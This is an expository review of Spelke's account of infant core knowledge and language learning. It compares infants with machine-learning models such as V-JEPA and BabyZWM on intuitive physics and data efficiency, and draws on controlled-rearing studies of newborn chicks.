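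Infants learn some of the grammar sooner. Every language has content words, such as nouns and verbs, and function words, such as "the" and "he", which tend to be shorter, weaker and more frequent. Newborns can hear the difference between the two kinds in English, even if their mothers spoke another language during pregnancy. In one experiment, German 4-month-olds listened to Italian sentences in which certain function words and endings belonged together, as "is" and "-ing" do in "is dancing". After a single session, their brain activity changed when they heard a wrong combination. German adults tested in the same way did not show this response.

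Languages also differ in where function words usually go. By about 7 months, infants know the usual order in their own language and expect an invented language to follow it, unless they hear cues that it doesn't.

Infants learn abstract features of language before they know many particular words. In this respect language resembles core knowledge, but Spelke does not count it as a core system because it is unique to humans, infants' knowledge of it differs from one language to another even at birth, and the ability to learn new languages declines with age. Carey suggests that children learn language through a seventh core system. Spelke took no position on this in the book.

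### From two names to new concepts

The first step beyond core knowledge comes at about 9 months. In the duck-and-shoe experiment, infants did not expect to find two objects behind the screen. Fei Xu repeated this kind of experiment with an adult naming the objects. Infants expected two objects if they heard "Look, a truck" and "Look, a duck", but not if they heard "Look, a toy" both times or just "Look at this".

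Magalhães describes a related finding with older infants, around their first birthday. They treated a cup and a bottle as different objects, but not a sippy cup and a teacup, which are both called cups in English.

Spelke thinks names let infants combine what separate core systems represent. The object system detects one moving body, while the form system detects two different shapes. Without names, infants rely on the object system. A noun represents a thing as both a body and a form, and takes far less space than a simulation would.

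The second step, at about 10 months, is the concept of a social agent. When someone says "Look, a duck", they are engaging with the infant while directing attention to an object. To understand this, the infant has to combine the expectation from the agent system that people act efficiently on things they can see with the expectation from the social system that people share experiences. Infants then begin to understand what it means to offer someone an object. Over the next few months they start pointing, following other people's pointing, and looking back and forth between an object and a partner.

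Infants develop a new concept of mental states at about 12 months. An infant hears people call the same pet "animal", "dog" and "Rover", and may notice that each word conveys a different way of seeing it. Spelke suggests that infants then begin to understand mental states both as being about something and as experiences that people can share. This is the more speculative of the two proposals. In 2024 she, Woo and Chisholm published a paper on whether toddlers reason about other people's experiences of objects. Its subtitle, *A limit to early mental state reasoning*, suggests that the ability is at least incomplete after the first birthday.

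### Does language bring the new concepts?

Spelke says it is an open question whether language causes these changes or merely reflects them. She leans towards thinking it causes them, because words can combine and can distinguish between thoughts that pointing cannot. Someone who points at a duck might mean that it's a duck, that it's the family pet or that spring has come.

Revencu and Csibra (2023), in *The missing link between core knowledge and language*, accept the six core systems but doubt that learning a language is enough to explain how freely people form new thoughts. They also reject the claim that language gives infants a new concept of people. One difficulty, which Spelke raises herself, is that infants seem to need some grasp of a speaker's intentions before they can treat "Look, a duck" as an invitation. If so, they must already have part of the concept that language is supposed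 to give them. Another difficulty is that nobody has shown experimentally that the combined concept escapes the competition between the two core systems.

Spelke replied to the *Mind & Language* reviews in an article that Harvard's Laboratory for Developmental Studies lists as *Core knowledge, language learning, and the origins of morality and pedagogy* (2023). In her response to the later commentaries, she stands by her claim. But she thinks infants can learn, even without language, that certain social gestures tend to come before or after certain actions on objects, and she regrets not having considered how this weaker understanding might work together with language. It could provide the starting point that her account seems to need, but she has not yet explained how.

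There is also evidence that language affects thought earlier than Spelke proposes. Sandra Waxman found that listening to speech helps even 3-month-olds group pictures of dinosaurs into a category. But lemur calls help them too, so Spelke suggests that the sounds may simply make infants pay attention.

Susan Goldin-Meadow, who studies deaf children whose hearing parents do not sign, offers the most informative challenge. These children invent their own gestural language, called homesign. If they come to understand giving as other children do, they cannot have got the concept by learning an existing language. Spelke says that in that case "Goldin-Meadow wins", because what matters would be having a language rather than learning one from others.

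But she expects homesigners to learn more slowly from their culture, because their language has not been shaped by generations of speakers. She cites studies in which adult homesigners, or adult users of new sign languages, had limited mastery of exact numbers, spatial relations and mental states. These findings support her view of cultural learning, but they do not address whether young homesigners understand people as social agents.

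### The curse of a compositional mind

Being able to combine concepts freely creates a problem that Spelke calls the curse of a compositional mind. A mind with 1,000 concepts can form almost half a million pairs, and far more combinations of three or four. Most will be useless, and a child has to find the useful ones.

Spelke argues that language helps children find useful concepts, because other people have already done much of the searching. The words that children hear most often tend to stand for concepts that people in their culture find useful. Speakers also try to be brief, which limits how much a child has to consider at once. They try to be relevant too, so children hear a word in situations where the concept applies. Languages keep adapting in this way. Alan Turing wrote of "computing machinery" in 1950, and the single word "computer" replaced the phrase once the machines became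 common.

Margolis and Laurence (2024), in *Concepts, Core Knowledge, and the Rationalism-Empiricism Debate*, agree that learners face too many possibilities but deny that this is a reason to posit fewer innate concepts. A learner with only sensory concepts could also combine them endlessly without finding the right idea. Adults have many more abstract concepts than infants and still learn. Some concepts also seem to need an innate starting point. For example, it is hard to see how a child could learn what "might have been" means without already having some idea of possibility.

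Spelke replies that a rich stock of innate concepts would make learning slow, unless core knowledge and other people's speech narrowed the search, but that she never claimed it would make learning impossible. This deals with the example of adults, who have language to guide them, but not with the point about sensory concepts, which suggests that a small innate stock doesn't prevent the curse.

Spelke concedes that the idea of possibility may be innate. When a rat meets an unexpected barrier, it pauses, and the brain cells that represent places fire in sequences that correspond to different routes to its goal. Researchers have found such sequences even in animals that had not yet travelled anywhere. She concludes that the idea of possibility builds on the core place system, but that animals also need something extra to distinguish imagined journeys from real ones. This brings her closer to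 Margolis and Laurence's view that the six systems are not enough.

### The sequel

*How Children Learn* will follow children up to the start of school. Spelke lists its subjects in the prologue to the first volume: the forms and functions of objects, including tools; pictures, maps, letters and numerals; the natural numbers; Euclidean geometry; mental states such as beliefs; and the structure of the social world.

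In response to the commentaries, Spelke admits that she never asked what babies know about themselves, and says she will think more about this for the sequel. She suspects that explicit self-knowledge is learned, because 1-year-olds who see an object do something surprising investigate the object, while adults at a magic show assume they missed something.

She also plans to discuss how language might turn core number and geometry into mathematics. The core number system cannot represent three people, three animals and three shoes as examples of the same number, because attending to the objects interferes with attending to how many there are. Language might solve this because it can combine smaller units into larger ones. Spelke gave no publication date for the book in her 2024 response, and Magalhães was still waiting for it at the end of that year.

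## Infants compared with learning machines

In her prologue, Spelke writes that artificial intelligence has produced machines that speed up some of the slow, general learning that Pavlov's dogs relied on. The biggest machines beat people at chess and Go by processing more information than anyone could gather in a lifetime. Infants need far less information, and Spelke attributes this difference to core knowledge and language.

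Comparing infants with learning machines raises three separate questions: what machines can do, how much experience they need, and whether infants' knowledge is innate. A machine might match infants on every test but need far more data. Even if it matched them after training on the same data, infants might have been born with the knowledge that the machine had to learn.

Giorgio Vallortigara, who studies newly hatched chicks and commented on the book, takes the book to suggest that AI systems would learn faster with some built-in assumptions about the world. Chicks seem to have such assumptions, since they approach face-like patterns and things that move like animals without training. This usually leads them to their mother, although a polecat's face attracts them as much as a hen's. But some of these preferences last only a short period early in life, and Vallortigara suspects that a machine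 with permanent assumptions might learn badly.

### Knowledge as a game engine

Spelke favours an account of core knowledge from Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum, computational cognitive scientists who have published with her. They compare infants' knowledge of objects to a physics engine, the part of a video game that simulates how things move. The engine stores each object's size, rough shape, mass, position and motion. It uses approximate Newtonian mechanics to calculate where everything will be a moment later, then repeats the calculation.

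Suppose a ball rolls at 10 centimetres a second behind a screen 30 centimetres wide. The engine keeps moving the ball 1 centimetre every tenth of a second while the ball is hidden, so it predicts that the ball will come out on the other side after three seconds. An infant with an engine like this would expect the ball to keep existing and to reappear on time.

Now suppose the ball doesn't come out. Running the engine backwards means working out what hidden arrangement would have produced this result, such as a solid block behind the screen or nothing at all. The engine simulates each possibility, and Bayes' rule combines how well it fits the result with how likely it was to begin with. Say there was a 10% chance of a block, that a block would stop the ball 95% of the time, and that without a block the ball would fail to appear 1% of the time. The probability of a block is now 0.095 / (0.095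 + 0.009), or about 91%. In the same way, an infant might infer an object's weight, solidity or hidden location.

This would explain how infants' knowledge of objects can be abstract and still yield precise predictions. It might also explain why infants in the duck-and-shoe experiment did not expect two objects, since an engine that stores only rough shapes would make little use of the differences between a duck and a shoe.

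The account does not explain where the engine comes from. Spelke guesses that it starts to form before birth, when spontaneous activity beneath the cortex might simulate solid bodies moving and colliding. Her closest evidence is activity in fetal mice that resembles optic flow. Some computer simulations make the idea more plausible. *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024) cites networks that developed useful visual biases on their own, from waves of activity like those in the retina and a rule that adjusts connections according to the timing of signals. But Spelke acknowledges that the brain evidence for mental simulation in navigation comes from animals and human adults, not young children.

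### What machines can do

Spelke suggests evaluating computer models against data from infants and cites the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, which Gandhi and colleagues published in 2021. The benchmark uses tasks adapted from infant research to test whether a program can make sense of other agents' goals, preferences and actions. The deep-learning models Gandhi's team tried did not reason as infants do. In 2022 Piloto and colleagues had more success with objects. Their network learned several physical concepts from video, but only if its design divided the scene into separate objects.

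Models closer to the ones Spelke favours have done well on tests of this kind. *What Children Can Teach Us About Building Better AI* (MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, 2025) describes a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA to build machines with an infant's common sense. An MIT group combined a neural network with a program that infers what an agent wants by running a model of the agent's planning backwards. The system succeeded on 98% of a series of tasks based on infant development. This result shows that a generative model can do what infants do, but it does not show that infants have such a model.

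The best evidence that a machine can learn such knowledge without a hand-built engine comes from Meta. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested V-JEPA, a network that learns from video without labels. During training, the researchers hide part of each clip. The network turns the visible part into a compact internal description and predicts the description of the hidden part. It doesn't have to predict individual pixels, so it can leave out unhelpful details.

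The test copied experiments on infants. The network processed pairs of videos that were identical except that one broke a physical rule, for example when a ball rolled behind a screen and never came out. The researchers defined the network's "surprise" as the difference between its prediction and what came next. They counted a pair as correct if the surprise was greater for the impossible video, so guessing would score 50%.

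Across three sets of videos, V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. On a private set of IntPhys videos, it did at least as well as people recruited online. A network that predicted pixels did barely better than untrained networks, as did two large models that answered in text, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced.

The results also varied widely by principle. On IntPhys, a smaller version of V-JEPA detected violations of object permanence 85.7% of the time, compared with 51.4% for untrained networks. On GRASP, it recognised when an object lacked support 98.1% of the time, compared with 58.4%. But it showed no reliable gain over untrained networks on solidity or collisions. Spelke holds that infants know objects are solid as well as persistent, so the network showed only part of the knowledge she attributes to them. Garrido and colleagues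 suggest that collisions may be too rare in the training videos, or that the network's memory of three or four seconds may be too short.

Results were much worse on a harder test. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, tested networks on videos from *IntPhys 2* (2025), which have changing shadows, more natural obstacles and sometimes a moving camera. They trained one version of V-JEPA on recordings from head cameras worn by three young children, and compared it with networks trained on other videos.

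| Learner | Unique training video | Correct on IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA, children's head cameras | 472 hours | 50% |
| V-JEPA 2, mostly internet video | over 1.73 million hours | 52% |
| VideoMAE, children's head cameras | 472 hours | 53% |
| V-JEPA, online tutorials | 128 hours | 54% |
| People | not applicable | 96.44% |

Garrido's group, which trained the network in the fourth row, had reported that 128 hours of video was enough for more than 70% accuracy on every property they considered in IntPhys. On the new videos in IntPhys 2, the network's accuracy was close to chance, so its earlier success must have depended partly on how simple the earlier videos were. But the displays infants see in the laboratory are also simple, and the people in the comparison were not infants, so we can't assume that a 4-month-old would do well on IntPhys 2.

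### How much experience machines need

The gap is widest for language. In *Babies vs Machines*, a Santa Fe Institute podcast episode, the Stanford psychologist Michael Frank estimates that a 5-year-old has heard at most about 60 million words. Recent language models train on at least 10 trillion, more than 160,000 times as many. Oppenheimer (2026), in *Baby Geniuses*, puts the ratio lower, at 10,000 to 100,000. Both estimates support Spelke's claim that children need far less information, but they provide little evidence about her core systems, most of which concern things infants understand before they understand words.

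The comparison is less one-sided for vision. V-JEPA 2 trained on 1.73 million hours of video, which would take a child about 500 years of waking life to watch. But a different network has learned a good deal from recordings of children's own experience.

Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained a network called BabyZWM on 868 hours of head-camera video from 34 children aged about 5 months to 5 years, which they estimate is about three months of waking experience. BabyZWM receives one complete frame and a tenth of the patches from another frame, taken less than half a second later, and has to fill in the rest. The complete frame shows what things look like and the few visible patches of the later frame show how they have moved, so the network has to separate appearance from motion to do well.

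Once the network is trained, the researchers can get answers from it without training it on another task. To find the edges of an object, they move one small patch of it and see what else moves in the network's prediction. Whatever moves with the patch belongs to the object. Infants in Kellman and Spelke's rod experiments relied on a similar cue.

BabyZWM was over 90% accurate at judging which of two points was farther away. It scored close to 100% on most of the short physical tasks, such as predicting what happens when a hand pushes an object or pulls away its support. A version trained on only 132 hours from one child did about as well on most tasks. These tests are limited, though. The researchers showed the network where the hand would end up, and counted a prediction as correct if it was closer to the real outcome than to the starting picture. They did not test object permanence, because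 the network compares only two frames and has no memory beyond them.

V-JEPA 2 did about as well as BabyZWM on the physical tasks when trained on its usual videos, but not when trained on the children's recordings. The shortage of data was therefore only part of the problem, because BabyZWM learned much more from the same recordings by using a different method.

Similar evidence exists for words. O'Doherty (2026), in *Modelling Infant Development*, a Stanford lecture, describes a model that learned from 61 hours of one child's recordings, containing 37,500 utterances. CLIP, a well-known model that also links pictures and text, trained on 400 million image-caption pairs. But O'Doherty notes that nobody compared the first model's word learning with the child's.

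The number of hours can also be misleading. Garrido and colleagues trained V-JEPA on 128 hours of video, but they replayed the video until the network had processed the equivalent of 30 years, going through each clip about 2,000 times. The network therefore needed little variety but a lot of repetition, whereas an infant sees each moment once, though it may replay some moments in memory.

### The same views as a newborn chick

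Researchers can control everything a chick sees from the moment it hatches, which makes a fairer comparison possible. In a study by Justin Wood, chicks hatched in darkness and spent their first two weeks alone in chambers where the only object was a virtual one on a screen, rocking back and forth. The chicks treated it as their mother. They later recognised it from new angles when it appeared opposite an unfamiliar object, even though turning an object can change its image more than replacing it with another object does.

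*Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (2021) contrasts this with machines, which typically needed thousands to millions of labelled images. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) turned the chick experiment into a test for artificial agents. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023) gave images from a simulated version of the chicks' chamber to vision transformers, a kind of network reputed to need a lot of data. The networks learned without labels, from the order in which the images arrived, and they too could recognise the object from new angles.

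On this task, the gap in data largely disappears when the machine gets the same input. But recognising one object is a modest achievement and is not core knowledge in Spelke's sense.

### Other explanations for children's efficiency

Where children do need less data, the reason may be something other than core knowledge. Linda Smith, a developmental psychologist at Indiana University, thinks the main reason is how their experience is organised. In the first three months babies mostly lie or sit where someone has put them, so what they see changes very slowly, which makes it easier to learn from. Her group trained networks on 400 million images from infants' head cameras. Networks trained on the images in order of the infants' age, from birth to 12 months, later learned the names of objects and actions better than networks trained on them in reverse or shuffled order.

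Children also choose much of what they experience. Chen Yu, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin, found that when toddlers and parents looked at picture books together, the toddlers' pointing clarified what a word meant more than their parents' pointing did. A network trained on recordings gets the results of a child's choices but can't choose what it experiences.

Frank, who also worked on BabyZWM, warns that children's recordings are a difficult source of data. A child may see the same truck every day and only one dog, and models trained on such videos have been poor at recognising other dogs. He thinks the models could be missing a body, other people who teach, or built-in concepts of objects and agents. Spelke's explanation is the last of these, but the difference in data alone cannot show which is right.

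### If a machine can learn it, is it innate?

Garrido and colleagues make a serious case that understanding intuitive physics does not require hardwired core knowledge. A network that acquires such knowledge from video removes the common argument that it must be innate because experience could never provide it. V-JEPA performed near chance before training, so its success came from training, and nobody gave it a concept of an object. Its exact training task mattered little, since hiding random parts of the video lowered its IntPhys score by only about 5 points. When the critical event happened out of sight, its performance rose and fell with people's, as one would expect if the two had learned something similar.

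The amount of time available for learning also strengthens Moore and Lewkowicz's objection about older infants. At the rate Aw and colleagues assume, 128 hours is about two weeks of waking life, and a 4-month-old has had far more than that.

But Spelke relies more on evidence from newborns and controlled rearing than on the claim that this knowledge is impossible to learn. Training a robot to avoid drops would show that the behavior can be learned, but Gibson's rats avoided the cliff the first time they saw light. The head-camera recordings also start when children are about 5 or 6 months old, so a network trained on them is trained on scenes that newborns have not seen.

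The chick experiments test this most directly. *Object permanence in newborn chicks* describes chicks raised in a virtual world where nothing went behind anything else. When objects later disappeared from view, the chicks behaved as if the objects still existed. Other chicks behaved the same way after seeing thousands of events that violated object permanence and none that were consistent with it. A system that learned only from its surroundings should have come to expect the opposite.

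Chicks still seem to need some experience, since earlier work found that they develop object permanence only if they see objects moving slowly along continuous paths. Their object permanence might therefore count as partly learned under Spelke's revised definition of learning. She could reply that seeing slow motion merely allows vision to develop normally, as a few days of light did for Gibson's cats. To decide between these readings, researchers would need to know how seeing slow motion affects the chick's brain.

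Aw and colleagues distinguish between innate concepts, such as that of a lasting object, and innate ways of learning, such as a tendency to predict what comes next. Everyone in this debate accepts some innate machinery. As Spelke points out, even the classical empiricists, who held that knowledge comes from experience, assumed innate senses and an innate ability to learn by association. Engineers likewise choose a network's structure and training task before training it on any video. The disagreement is over whether infants also start with concepts.

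Spelke objects to assuming learning until someone disproves it, partly because this would make experiments on infants' learning seem unnecessary. The same objection applies to assuming innateness. A useful next experiment would be to train networks on exactly what the chicks in the virtual world saw, including the impossible events. If a network with no built-in concept of an object learned to treat objects as permanent, a general way of learning might be enough to explain the chicks' behavior. If it learned that objects vanish, the chicks must have something the network lacks.
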